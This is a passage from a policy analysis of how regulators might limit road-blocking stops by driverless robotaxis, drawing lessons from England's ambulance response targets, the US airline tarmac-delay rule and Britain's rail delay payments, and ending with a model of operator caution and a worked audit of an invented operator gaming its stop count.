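The company that wants permission to drive usually writes its own safety case and decides what the top claim means. Koopman and Widen note that UL 4600 defines "safe" by reference to the safety case, which gives whoever writes it wide latitude. Koopman and Kane add that, under the standard, anything missing from the safety case is by definition unrelated to safety. They meant this as a reason to include everything relevant, but a company that left out blocked fire engines could use it to argue that blocking them was only a service problem.

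Waymo has tried to limit this bias. Favarò and colleagues explain that certified safety experts led the team that wrote the safety case, and that this team was independent of the people who developed the methods. The owners of each method then checked the safety case for accuracy, and another independent reviewer looked for bias. These precautions should catch honest mistakes. But the bias reviewer worked inside Waymo, and the company's Safety Board approves the targets and the release.

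The Safety Board also weighs the criteria together. Waymo has sometimes blocked or restricted a deployment because of one event, but it seldom judges the overall risk unreasonable on the basis of a single failing indicator. A release could therefore miss its target for stops and still go ahead because it performed well on crashes. A fire chief whose engine cannot leave the station may object to that balance, even if an engineer considers it fair.

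A regulator could write the few claims that protect people outside the company, such as those on emergency access and shared outages, and set their thresholds. The company would supply the argument and evidence, because it knows its software best and there is too much evidence for outside reviewers to take over the whole job. The fire department could run the drills for the Access claim, and its incident reports could be used in the indicator, so the company would not be the only judge of whether its cars had been in the way.

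## What delay targets did to ambulances, airlines and railways

No regulator has yet limited driverless stops for long enough to learn how operators respond. But ambulance services, airlines and railways have faced targets or charges for delays for years. Ambulance services and airlines reduced the delays that officials measured. Some ambulance services also altered their records, and airlines cancelled more flights.

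### England's eight-minute ambulance target

By March 2001, English ambulance services had to be reaching 75% of category A calls (those that might be immediately life-threatening) within eight minutes. From 2002, the government used the target in its "star ratings", which gave each health service organisation between zero and three stars. A service that reached fewer than 65% of these calls in time got no stars. Newspapers published the ratings, and the chief executive of a zero-rated organisation could lose their job.

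Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland adopted the same target but did not publicly rank their ambulance services. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, treated this difference as a natural experiment. They also compared the calls that mattered most to an English service's rating with those that mattered less. The table shows how many of England's 31 services (32 in the first year) met three standards.

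| Year to March | Category A: 75% within 8 minutes | Less urgent calls: 95% within 14 minutes (urban) or 19 (rural) | Less urgent calls: 75% within 8 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 3 | 13 | 1 |
| 2002 | 13 | 18 | 1 |
| 2003 | 17 | 13 | 1 |
| 2004 | 22 | 11 | 1 |
| 2005 | 26 | 7 | 1 |

The first standard was a key target in the ratings, and chief executives could lose their jobs for missing it. The second counted for less, and officials dropped it for part of the final year. The third did not count at all. Services improved greatly on the first standard and hardly at all on the other two.

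Wales never met the 75% target, and its government lowered it to 65% in 2004 and 60% in 2005. Scotland had reached fewer than 60% of its category A calls in time since 2004, and Northern Ireland reached 51% in the year to March 2006.

The star ratings may not explain all of England's large lead. Auditors in Wales found inflexible shifts, old ambulances and weak management, which would have slowed the service under any system. Money is a less likely explanation, because the Welsh service spent more per person than rural English services and was still slower. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of public embarrassment from that of the threat to chief executives' jobs, since English services faced both.

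There is direct evidence that some ambulance services changed how they worked. Essex improved its staffing, bought new vehicles and trained emergency care practitioners. London's service raised the share of category A calls it reached in time from 40% to 75.1%, and auditors attributed the improvement to better planning and management.

### Times that stopped at eight minutes

Some of the improvement existed only in the records. Inspectors from the Commission for Health Improvement found that one ambulance service had "corrected" response times of more than eight minutes to less than eight. They reanalysed the data for all of England and found such corrections at about a third of services.

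The inspectors looked for a sudden drop in the number of calls with response times just over eight minutes. They fitted a trend to the calls that a service had recorded with response times between 7:01 and 8:00, used it to predict the number between 8:01 and 9:00, and compared that with the number recorded. Suppose the count in each ten-second band falls steadily from 600 to 500 during the eighth minute. If the trend continues, the next minute should contain about 2,580 calls. If the service recorded only 1,500, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap.

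An odd pattern does not always mean cheating. One service's records had a spike at every whole minute because staff rounded many of the times they entered by hand.

Bevan and Hamblin reported that the largest corrections would have improved a service's figure by at most 6%, while performance had improved by up to 20% since 1999. The gains at the services that improved most therefore seem to have been mostly real.

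That calculation covers corrected times but not changes in which calls counted. Each service decided which calls were life-threatening, and the share of emergency calls put in category A varied fivefold between services. Staff at many services alleged that controllers chose the category according to whether an ambulance could arrive in time, or changed it afterwards. Inspectors found hard evidence of this only once, but the variation between services makes it difficult to know what a 75% success rate meant.

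Some ambulance services continued to record response times inaccurately after inspectors had described the problem. A 2006 government audit found inaccurate records at six of the 31 services. Some had started the clock late, some had not synchronised the control room's clocks with the paramedics', and some had changed a call's category after the job was done. In Wiltshire, which inspectors had already identified as one of the worst offenders, control room staff manually changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006.

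### Patients the target left out

The government had chosen eight minutes partly because it expected faster responses to heart attacks to save up to 1,800 lives a year. In a Scottish study that Bevan and Hamblin cite, 6% of cardiac arrest patients reached by ambulance within 14 minutes survived to leave hospital. The researchers estimated that reaching them all within eight minutes, or within five, would have raised this to between 8% and 10%.

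Survival improves with every minute saved, but a faster response helped a service meet the target only if it brought the call under eight minutes. Many staff believed that arriving in 8.01 minutes counted as a failure even if they saved the patient. Some services allegedly moved ambulances from rural areas to towns, where they could reach more calls in time. Urgent requests from family doctors fell outside category A, so services could give them lower priority.

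Hospitals had a separate target to deal with emergency patients within four hours. Some kept patients waiting outside in ambulances until staff were confident of meeting it, so those ambulances couldn't answer other calls. To catch such effects, Bevan and Hamblin recommended also measuring how often crews restarted a patient's heart. If response times improved but that figure did not, officials would have a reason to check the times.

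The government published its last star ratings in 2005, but the eight-minute target survived. In 2009–10 English services reached 74.3% of category A calls within eight minutes, according to the National Audit Office's *Transforming NHS ambulance services* (2011). That was close to the target, even though a 2005 review had changed the rules so that the clock started as soon as a call reached the control room.

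Ambulance services also met their response-time target by sending several vehicles to the same incident, which was expensive. The National Audit Office reported that the focus on speed had made this more common, adding up to millions of unnecessary journeys.

Later reforms gave call handlers more time to assess calls that were unlikely to be life-threatening. They also added targets based on treatment, such as how soon a stroke patient receives a scan or clot-dissolving drugs. Bruce Keogh, then medical director of NHS England, said the changes would end a culture of "hitting the target but missing the point", according to Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service*.

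### Three hours on the tarmac

In April 2010, USDOT limited how long airlines could keep passengers on a grounded domestic flight. The aircraft had to take off or let passengers off within three hours, except when this would endanger safety or security or seriously disrupt the airport. The maximum fine was $27,500 per violation. Because the law did not define a violation, airlines assumed that USDOT could count each passenger separately, so the fine for a flight with 150 people aboard might reach $4.1 million.

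Waits of more than three hours fell from 693 in the year before the rule to 20 in the year after, according to *Airline Passenger Protections* (2011), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. None of the 20 lasted more than four hours.

Long tarmac waits had already been falling since 2007, partly because airlines were scheduling fewer flights. To account for this, Yan, Vaze and colleagues, in *Tarmac Delay Policies*, compared 2009 with 2013, when the number of scheduled flights was almost the same. Average flight delays were about 10% longer in 2013, but the number of flights that waited at least three hours to take off fell from 604 to 11, so less congestion at airports is unlikely to explain the fall.

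Airlines could also avoid a long wait by cancelling the flight. GAO compared cancellations from May to September 2009 with the same months of 2010, using two statistical models to control for weather, airline characteristics and flight details.

| When the airline cancelled | Share of flights cancelled, 2009 | Share of flights cancelled, 2010 | Likelihood after controls, 2010 against 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
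| Before leaving the gate | 0.98% | 1.16% | 24% higher |
| After 1–60 minutes on the tarmac | 0.03% | 0.03% | 31% higher |
| After 61–120 minutes | 1.16% | 2.23% | More than twice as high |
| After 121–180 minutes | 6.19% | 17.34% | More than three times as high |

The likelihood of cancellation rose most for flights on the tarmac, but most of the additional cancellations happened at the gate. Airlines cancelled 5,068 more flights in the summer of 2010 than in the summer of 2009, and 4,824 of them, or 95%, never left the gate. Their passengers did not appear in any figure for tarmac delays. GAO could not prove that the tarmac delay rule caused the increase, because other changes between the two summers might have contributed.

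USDOT argued that the rule had caused few cancellations, if any. It noted that airlines had cancelled only six more flights after waits of two hours or more between May and October than in the same months a year earlier. But GAO noted that the number of such waits had fallen by more than half, so airlines were much more likely to cancel a flight that waited that long. USDOT's count also left out flights that airlines cancelled early to avoid a long wait.

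### How long the cancellations lasted

GAO had only one summer of data from after the rule. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Effects of the Tarmac Delay Rule on Flight Cancellations and Delays* (2016) followed flights to the end of 2014. Its economists expected the rule to have the greatest effect on routes with a history of long waits. They compared cancellations on these routes with cancellations in a simulated group, built from other routes to match the earlier pattern.

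They found that the rule increased cancellations for three years, after which rates returned to what they would have been without it. Among the tenth of flights with the most frequent waits of two hours or more, the increase was seven cancellations a day, or about 2,550 a year. In the rule's first year, there were 673 fewer waits of more than three hours than the year before. Shorter waits also became less common, so passengers beyond those on the 673 flights benefited, but over its first three years the rule clearly did less good overall than the headline figure suggests.

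The inspectors did not establish why the effect faded. Airlines may have learned to manage departures better, since long waits remained rare after cancellations returned to normal. They may also have learned that they would not have to pay the maximum fine. By mid-January 2015, USDOT had fined airlines $5.24 million in total, according to Yan and colleagues. The largest was $1.6 million, which Southwest paid for 16 flights, or $100,000 each.

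The threat of a fine seems to have mattered more in the early years. In *Flight cancellation as a reaction to the tarmac delay rule*, Fukui and Nagata (2014) studied airlines between 2008 and 2012 and concluded that those under investigation cancelled flights pre-emptively, affecting about 308,900 passengers, and held more flights at the gate. The DOT Office of Inspector General saw no obvious link between the rule and gate delays, but it did not control for other causes in that part of its work.

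Whether passengers gained overall depends on how long cancellations delay them. Yan and colleagues simulated cancelling some or all of the flights with the longest tarmac waits in 2007 and estimated when the passengers would have arrived on other flights. For each minute a passenger was spared on the tarmac, total passenger delay rose by about three minutes.

A three-hour limit might still be worthwhile at that rate, because an hour at home or in a terminal is less unpleasant than an hour in a parked aircraft without food. The simulation also models airlines that cancel flights in response to the rule, but the inspectors found that airlines eventually stopped doing this. Yan and colleagues suggested raising the limit to 3.5 hours and applying it only to flights due to leave before 5 p.m., because passengers on later flights may have to wait until morning for another. With changes like these,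 the added delay would be less than half the time saved on the tarmac.

In August 2011, USDOT extended the rule to smaller airports and to international flights, with a four-hour limit for the latter. It later fined American Airlines $4.1 million, a record at the time, according to Air Freight News' *American Airlines hit with largest-ever tarmac delay fine*.

Larger fines may not be enough. Ehime University's *Are Penalties a Deterrent or a “Price”?* summarises a 2026 paper by Fukui, Dresner and Miyoshi, which compared airlines that USDOT had fined with others during severe weather. Improvements after a fine were modest and often temporary, and fines had less effect when they were small relative to an airline's profits. The team's unfinished follow-up study suggests that waits of just under three hours may become more common. By contrast, the inspectors found that waits of at least one hour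 had fallen by 46% and those of at least two hours by 70%. Both findings can be true because the inspectors studied the whole industry under the new rule, while Fukui's team is studying how airlines respond to the size of fines.

### Payments for late trains in Britain

Britain's railway uses payments in both directions instead of a target or a fine. Network Rail runs the tracks, and separate companies have run most of the trains. When one side delays the other, Schedule 8 of their contract determines who pays. According to Network Rail's *Payments for disruption on the railway*, the payments are automatic and should leave each side "financially harmless" when the other delays it.

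Before anyone pays for a train delay, staff have to decide who was responsible. If the delay is three minutes or more, they must identify the incident behind each minute, according to *Delay attribution review* (2019), slides from a workshop held by the regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR). Network Rail is responsible for anything within its control as network operator, even if it did nothing wrong, and the same principle applies to train companies. If a broken signal holds one train for six minutes and that train then delays another, staff also have to trace the cause of the second delay.

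The industry's rulebook covers many awkward cases. The list of amendments in Network Rail's *April 2025 DAPR* (2025) includes rules for equipment in which engineers found no fault, lost time that a train later made up, and failures of the system that records train movements.

The payments depend on the minutes that staff attribute, but there is no fixed charge per minute. ORR explains that each group of services has a benchmark, the average delay it expects one side to cause the other. If Network Rail does worse than its benchmark, it pays the train company, and if it does better, the company pays Network Rail. Network Rail's *Technical overview payments relating to disruption* (2019) adds that the rate applies to passengers' average lateness across a whole route over a whole day.

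Suppose Network Rail's benchmark on a route is 1.5 minutes of average lateness and the rate is £2,000 per minute. If it causes an average of 2 minutes of lateness in a day, it pays the train company £1,000. If it causes 1.2 minutes, the company pays it £600.

ORR bases the rate on how much ticket revenue a train company gains or loses when punctuality changes, according to its *Schedule 8 performance regime*. The rate therefore reflects the company's loss, not the passengers'. The rate per minute of delay could be low on a route where people have no other way to get to work, because most of them will keep buying tickets however late the trains run.

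Large sums depend on these decisions. Network Rail's net payments, including compensation for closing lines for engineering work, came to more than £100 million in 2014–15, according to TransportXtra's *ORR prepares for rail compensation reform*.

The system also needs many people to run it. *More clarity needed over rail contract incentives, says ORR* (Clark, 2021) reports that the government, in its 2021 rail plan, was scathing about the industry's nearly 400 full-time "train delay attributors", who argue about whose fault a delay is. ORR replied that the industry would still need to attribute delays under the government's planned new contracts.

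A review of how rail delays are attributed recommended looking for incidents where joint responsibility would be fairer, and automating more of the work on knock-on delays. ORR, Britain's rail regulator, also considered whether voting rights on the board that governs the attribution rulebook might block changes to it.

The evidence that payments distort decisions is weaker. People across the industry told researchers for ORR's *Review of Rail Performance Incentives* (2020) that some incentives discouraged companies from working together. This is plausible, since a company that helps to solve a shared problem may worry about accepting blame for it. But these were opinions, and the study did not measure how many delays lasted longer as a result. These reviews also can't show whether Schedule 8 made trains more punctual, because there was no similar railway without payments to compare.

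The government plans to bring the tracks and most passenger services together under Great British Railways, which would then be making Schedule 8 payments to itself. ORR's *Schedule 4 & 8 conclusions and consultation* proposes a way to remove most of these payments for the new body's contracted operators if the law changes. Other operators would keep the payments, and everyone would continue to attribute delays.

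### Four responses to a delay target

Organisations under a delay target may improve the service, alter the records, focus on cases near the cut-off, or move the harm to something nobody measures. The ambulance, airline and railway cases suggest which features of a rule encourage each response.

Real improvement came when managers faced serious consequences. English ambulance managers could lose their jobs, and airlines feared fines of millions of dollars for a single flight. Both also had practical ways to respond, such as changing shifts or bringing an aircraft back to the gate sooner. A driverless vehicle company has similar options, and its vehicle logs would make any improvement easier to verify.

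Staff **altered records** where those under pressure to meet targets also entered the times and chose the categories. A driverless car logs its own stops, so changing a time would mean tampering with the log, which is harder to excuse as a correction. But the company still keeps the log and often decides how to classify a stop, for example whether the car needed help. On Britain's railway, people can argue at length about the cause of a delay even when they agree on how long it lasted.

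Counting every case as a pass or a failure naturally concentrates effort near the cut-off. An ambulance that was going to miss the eight-minute target could not improve its service's score on that target by arriving in 9 minutes instead of 13. SB 1246's 30-minute cut-off for emergency obstructions has the same weakness. Rail payments largely avoid it because they change with average lateness. If many driverless stops ended just before a limit, the logs would at least show whether the cars had really moved. Inspectors could not check an ambulance service's handwritten times in this way.

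When a rule covered only one bad outcome, harm shifted to others. The tarmac rule penalised American airlines for long waits on board but not for cancellations, for which they owed passengers a refund but no compensation. The ambulance target left out family doctors' requests and the cost of sending extra vehicles. Better vehicle logs would not solve this problem, because a car's position and stopping time do not show what happened to someone who never got a ride.

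GAO could detect the extra cancellations because airlines were already reporting them and USDOT had begun collecting fuller tarmac data 18 months before the rule took effect. A regulator planning a limit on driverless stops would likewise need to choose which other outcomes to watch and start recording them before the limit applies.

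## Checking whether a stop metric only moves the harm

Crashes are the first outcome to watch alongside a limit on stops, because an operator can make its cars stop less often by making them less cautious.

### How a price changes caution

Suppose an operator can set how much doubt its cars tolerate before they stop. A more cautious setting produces more unplanned stops, S, and fewer crashes, C. If the operator pays p_s for each stop and p_c for each crash, it will choose the setting that minimises:

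**p_s·S + p_c·C**

Other people suffer harm worth h_s from each stop and h_c from each crash, so the best setting for society minimises:

**h_s·S + h_c·C**

The operator will keep reducing caution as long as doing so avoids more than p_c/p_s stops per extra crash, because the avoided stops then save it more than the crash costs it. Society should accept the extra crash only if the reduction avoids more than h_c/h_s stops. These thresholds are equal only when the operator weighs a stop against a crash in the same proportion as society does, so that p_s/p_c = h_s/h_c.

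This table gives invented rates for five settings, where halving the stops doubles the crashes. The harm figures are $500 per stop and $50,000 per crash. The $500 is close to the earlier estimate for a 10-minute stop on the example street, including the small chance of delaying an ambulance. The $50,000 is roughly the average if one crash in eight injures someone and the rest only damage property.

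| Caution | Stops per million miles | Crashes per million miles | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 25 | 4 | $212,500 |
| Low | 50 | 2 | $125,000 |
| Medium | 100 | 1 | $100,000 |
| High | 200 | 0.5 | $125,000 |
| Very high | 400 | 0.25 | $212,500 |

Medium caution does the least harm, but whether the operator chooses it depends on the price of a stop. Assume each crash costs the operator the full $50,000 in repairs, claims and lost business.

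| Price of a stop | Setting the operator chooses | Cost to the operator | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | Very high caution | $12,500 | $212,500 |
| $500 | Medium caution | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| $5,000 | Very low caution | $325,000 | $212,500 |

If stops are free, the operator blocks the street 400 times to avoid a fraction of a crash. If the operator is charged ten times the harm each stop does, it makes 94% fewer stops but has 16 times as many crashes. Total harm is the same in both cases, but a regulator that looked only at stops would think the higher price had worked very well.

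The price does not have to be exact. Any price between $250 and $1,000 leads the operator to choose medium caution. If the operator could adjust caution continuously, double the correct price would raise total harm by only about 6%.

A permit limit on stops can have the same effect as a far larger pricing error. The simulated operator Omicron could have entered downtown San Francisco a year and a half earlier by avoiding about 150 stops. Earlier access would surely have been worth much more than $500 per stop, so an operator in that position would have a strong incentive to accept more crashes to avoid stops.

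The model leaves out improvements that reduce both harms, such as better software. An operator that paid $50 per stop and $5,000 per crash would still choose medium caution, because the ratio between the two charges is right, but it would have only a tenth of the proper incentive to invest in those improvements.

### Seven ways to lower the count

An operator can also lower its stop count without making its cars better at getting out of the way. Each method of doing this leaves evidence in other records.

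| Method | Effect on the count | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling a stop as a pick-up, a traffic queue or a police order | Fewer unplanned stops | Another category grows, while total standing time stays the same |
| Creeping forward to restart the clock | Several short stops replace a long one | The same car stops repeatedly within a few metres |
| Clearing the lane by blocking a bike lane or driveway | A shorter stop, or none | More stops in bike lanes, and more complaints from cyclists and residents |
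| Adding easy miles | Fewer stops per mile | The fleet's rate falls, but the rate on each type of road does not |
| Avoiding hard districts or hours | Fewer stops | Fewer miles there, and more riders who cannot get a car |
| Hurrying remote approvals | Shorter stops | Faster replies, followed by more violations and hard braking |
| Driving on where stopping was right | Fewer stops | More violations and near misses |

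A regulator can catch relabelling with a measure that doesn't depend on how stops are labelled, such as the total time a fleet's cars stood in travel lanes when traffic could have moved. It could deal with creeping by counting two stops as one unless the car drove at least 100 metres between them. Cars in slow traffic creep too, so a reviewer would have to check whether the vehicles ahead were moving.

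Clearing the lane is harder to judge because it is often the right thing to do. A robotaxi that leaves a bus lane to wait across a driveway may spare 45 bus riders a delay while inconveniencing one resident. But pulling over can also endanger cyclists. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* describes a lawsuit by a woman who was severely hurt in a bicycle crash with a Waymo in San Francisco. She claims that the car pulled over in a no-stopping zone beside a bike lane and that a passenger opened a door into her path. The lawsuit does not concern an attempt to improve a stop count, but a car that pulled over to end an unplanned stop could create the same hazard.

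A fleet can lower its stop rate by adding easy miles. Suppose it makes 100 stops in a million city miles, then adds a million freeway miles with only 10 stops. Its rate falls by 45%, from 100 to 55 per million miles, but it blocks city streets as often as before. Waymo's mix of roads has changed several times. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that the company began driverless freeway service in California in November 2025, paused it in May 2026, resumed in July and lost permission in November. Changes in its fleet-wide stop rate over that year would partly reflect how much freeway driving it did.

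*San Francisco County Transportation Authority Feedback on Proposed Regulations* (2025) asked the DMV to collect mileage by area, type of road and time of day, because rates vary with all three. It pointed out that a company could qualify for commercial service under the draft rules by driving the length of California and back 30 times.

SFCTA also noticed that the draft counted immobilizations over 12 months but miles over the whole life of a permit. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* still asks applicants for 12 months of immobilizations but states no period for their total test miles. Suppose an operator has driven 3 million miles, 1 million of them in the past year, and had 100 immobilizations that year. Its rate for the year is 100 per million miles, but dividing by all 3 million miles gives 33. The department can avoid this mistake if companies break their mileage down by month.

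Avoiding a difficult area can be a proper safety measure. *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that Waymo limited access to places where flash floods might occur after one of its cars drove into floodwater. A regulator should ask whether a real hazard justified avoiding the area and who lost service. A count of delays omits riders who cannot get a car, just as it omits airline passengers whose flights were cancelled.

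For remote approvals, SFCTA wanted monthly figures on the number of interventions, the delay in communications, and the ratio of remote staff to active cars, on average and at peak times. Those figures would show whether the staff were overstretched, but not whether their answers were right. An auditor could check the answers by showing a random sample of the scenes to a second remote assistant who doesn't know how the first one answered.

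### More assertive cars

Waymo's cars became more assertive in 2025. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) reported in June that they had begun rolling forward at crosswalks when a pedestrian had nearly finished crossing. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) described a car that changed lanes without signalling and another that police in San Bruno pulled over for an illegal U-turn.

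Chris Ludwick, a product director at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive" and that it could not have expanded in San Francisco otherwise. He said that cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. A Waymo stuck behind a stopped delivery truck will now cross a double yellow line to get round it, as a human driver would.

A limit on stops is largely meant to make cars go round obstacles instead of waiting behind them. One rider recalled sitting in a Waymo for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. A car that goes round the obstacle spares its rider and everyone behind it that delay, which may justify crossing a painted line when the road is clear.

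There is no evidence that stop metrics caused the change. Ludwick did not mention them in the article, and California did not require Waymo to stay under any limit on stops. The CPUC had begun collecting stop data that January, which might have added some pressure, but Waymo already had a commercial reason to annoy its riders and other drivers less.

### Cars that should have stopped

Waymo has also issued several recalls because its cars kept going when they should have stopped or turned away. In April 2026, an empty car in San Antonio drove onto a flooded road with a 40 mph limit. According to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026), the software could slow a car for standing water without bringing it to a full stop. Waymo recalled all 3,791 vehicles with the affected software, whether or not they had driven into water.

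In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles after its cars entered closed freeway construction zones at least 13 times, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026). In November it filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where people direct traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

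A car may fail to stop because it does not recognise a hazard, or because it recognises the hazard and continues anyway. Only the second mistake fits the caution model. The flooded road seems to be an example, since the car could detect the water. The construction zones may involve both mistakes. According to the June recall filing, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), cars might enter a zone by "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", by failing to recognise the zone, or both. Making a car better at avoiding one danger may therefore have made it worse at avoiding another, but none of these accounts connects the errors to stop counts.

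A driverless vehicle that keeps going instead of stopping can also block the road. Some Waymos in Austin drove onto a flooded street and stalled, so other drivers had to steer around them, according to WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026).

The clearest example of a bad remote approval also comes from Austin. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo with nobody aboard correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator.

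The report does not explain the wrong answer or indicate that the assistant was in a hurry. But the answer ended a stop that should have lasted longer, so the mistake would have improved the score on a metric that rewards short stops.

Five human drivers also passed the same bus that morning. Austin's school district had already documented 19 cases of Waymos illegally passing its buses. William Riggs, an engineering professor who has studied the cases, said in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymo was not entirely at fault in all of them.

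Riggs also expected software patches to stop the fleet from repeating an error, but the school bus cases suggest they may not. In a letter quoted by School Bus Fleet, the district said that five of the violations came after Waymo had assured it that updates were in place. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the December 2025 recall had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after the date on which Waymo said its fix was fully deployed, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* (2026).

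The crash figures are more reassuring. In December 2025, Bindley reported Waymo's claim that its cars had 91% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or worse than human drivers. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reported the company's claim of 95% fewer serious crashes. The fleet drove many more miles between the two reports, so a large rise in serious crashes would probably have lowered the percentage. But both figures are cumulative and come from the company, and changes in where its cars drive could also affect them.

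The Los Angeles Times article on Waymo's falling crash rate did not separate freeways from city streets. The figures show no sign that more assertive driving has made Waymo's cars more dangerous overall, but they cannot rule out a smaller increase in risk in particular situations, such as around school buses.

### Checks to run together

A regulator should look at stop rates alongside the rates of crashes, hard braking and traffic violations. Crashes matter most but are too rare to reveal a change quickly. If an operator's crash rate rose from 1.0 to 1.3 per million miles, the regulator would need data from about 100 million miles before the change and 100 million after it to be reasonably sure that the rise was not due to chance. If hard braking rose by the same 30%, from 200 to 260 events per million miles, about half a million miles in each period would be enough.

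Hard braking is a less direct measure of harm, because a car may brake hard to correct its own mistake or to avoid someone else's. The California DMV proposed that companies explain the cause of every braking event when they apply to change a driverless testing permit, but dropped the idea as too burdensome. Requiring explanations for a random sample would take much less work and would show whether the operator's own cars were causing more of the events.

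The number of violation notices depends on how many police officers are watching. A rise is stronger evidence that the cars committed more violations if they drove on the same streets and police enforcement did not change.

The regulator also needs the length of every stop, including those too short to report individually. A cluster of stops just under two minutes would be suspicious, as was the shortage of response times just over eight minutes in English ambulance records.

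To deal with easy miles, the regulator can compare the same districts at the same hours. If an operator now drives less downtown, the regulator can multiply the new downtown stop rate by the old downtown mileage, do the same for each other district, and add the results. This gives the number of stops the operator would have made if it had kept its old mix of driving. This method does not work for a district the operator has left completely, so the regulator should report lost service separately.

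The regulator can also match incidents recorded by fire crews and transit agencies to the operator's reports and calculate what share the operator reported, even when the public sees only redacted filings. If the share falls after a limit takes effect, the operator may have started relabelling stops, or crews may have changed how carefully they fill in their reports.

Some stops need an exemption, so that no operator has a reason to move a car away from an injured person to keep its stop rate low. In January 2026, a Waymo in Santa Monica braked but still hit a child who was walking to school, then stopped in its lane. According to the NTSB, a remote assistant called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until police arrived. The child had minor injuries.

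As with police orders, an exemption should cover only the justified minutes, and auditors should check a random sample of claims. If they check 50 claims and find nothing wrong, the true share of false claims is probably below 6%. The penalty for a false claim has to rise as the chance of getting caught falls. If auditors check one claim in 20 and a false claim saves the operator $500, the penalty must be more than $10,000 to make cheating unprofitable.

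### A 40% fall in stops

Operator E, an invented company, made 1,000 stops of more than two minutes in 10 million miles last year and 900 in 15 million miles this year. Its rate fell by 40%, from 100 to 60 per million miles, and it has asked for permission to expand.

The extra 5 million miles were all on freeways, where its cars made only 20 of the stops. The table covers the same city streets and hours in both years, with 10 million miles in each. The last column shows the figures we would expect if the cars had really become 40% less likely to block the street without becoming less safe.

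| On the same streets and hours | Last year | This year | If the 40% fall were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops over 2 minutes | 1,000 | 880 | 600 |
| Stops over 15 minutes | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Stops of 90 seconds to 2 minutes | 300 | 480 | About 300 or fewer |
| Incidents recorded by fire crews and bus controllers | 200 | 200 | 120 |
| Share of those incidents that E reported | 90% | 80% | 90% |
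| Hard-braking events | 2,000 | 2,600 | 2,000 |
| Notices for moving violations | 20 | 44 | 20 |
| Crashes | 10 | 13 | 10 |

Removing the freeway miles reduces the improvement from 40% to 12%. The remaining 12% fall is entirely in stops of 2 to 15 minutes. The number of stops over 15 minutes, which cause most of the traffic delay, has not changed. There are also 180 more stops lasting just under two minutes.

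The city's records cast doubt on even the 12% fall. Crews and controllers recorded as many incidents as last year, but E reported 80% of them, down from 90%. Chance alone would produce a drop that large less than once in a hundred times. If the same shares apply to all of E's stops, the true number fell by about 1%, from about 1,110 to 1,100. This estimate is rough, because crews are probably more likely to notice the worst stops.

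The auditor then examines the vehicle logs for the 40 incidents that E left out this year. In 25 of them, the car had crept forward, which restarted the clock. In the other 15, E had labelled the stop as a traffic queue, although video shows the road ahead was clear.

Crashes rose from 10 to 13, which could easily be chance, but the rise in hard braking is far too large to be chance. Violations more than doubled. Closer policing might explain the violations, but not the braking. The simplest explanation is that E made its cars less cautious.

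The auditor can weigh these changes using the harm values from the caution model. If the auditor accepts E's own count, its cars made 120 fewer stops on city streets, a benefit of $60,000 at $500 per stop. Just over one extra crash would cancel that benefit. If the auditor corrects for the missing reports, the benefit is only about $5,500, or a ninth of the harm from one crash. Three extra crashes would cost $150,000.

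The regulator should conclude that harm did not fall and probably rose. It should refuse to count the 40% towards E's expansion, require E to correct its reports, and ask what changed in the software. It should also review a random sample of the hard-braking events. If most of the extra events were responses to other drivers' mistakes, the evidence that E's cars had become more dangerous would be much weaker, but E would still have failed to show that it blocks the street less.
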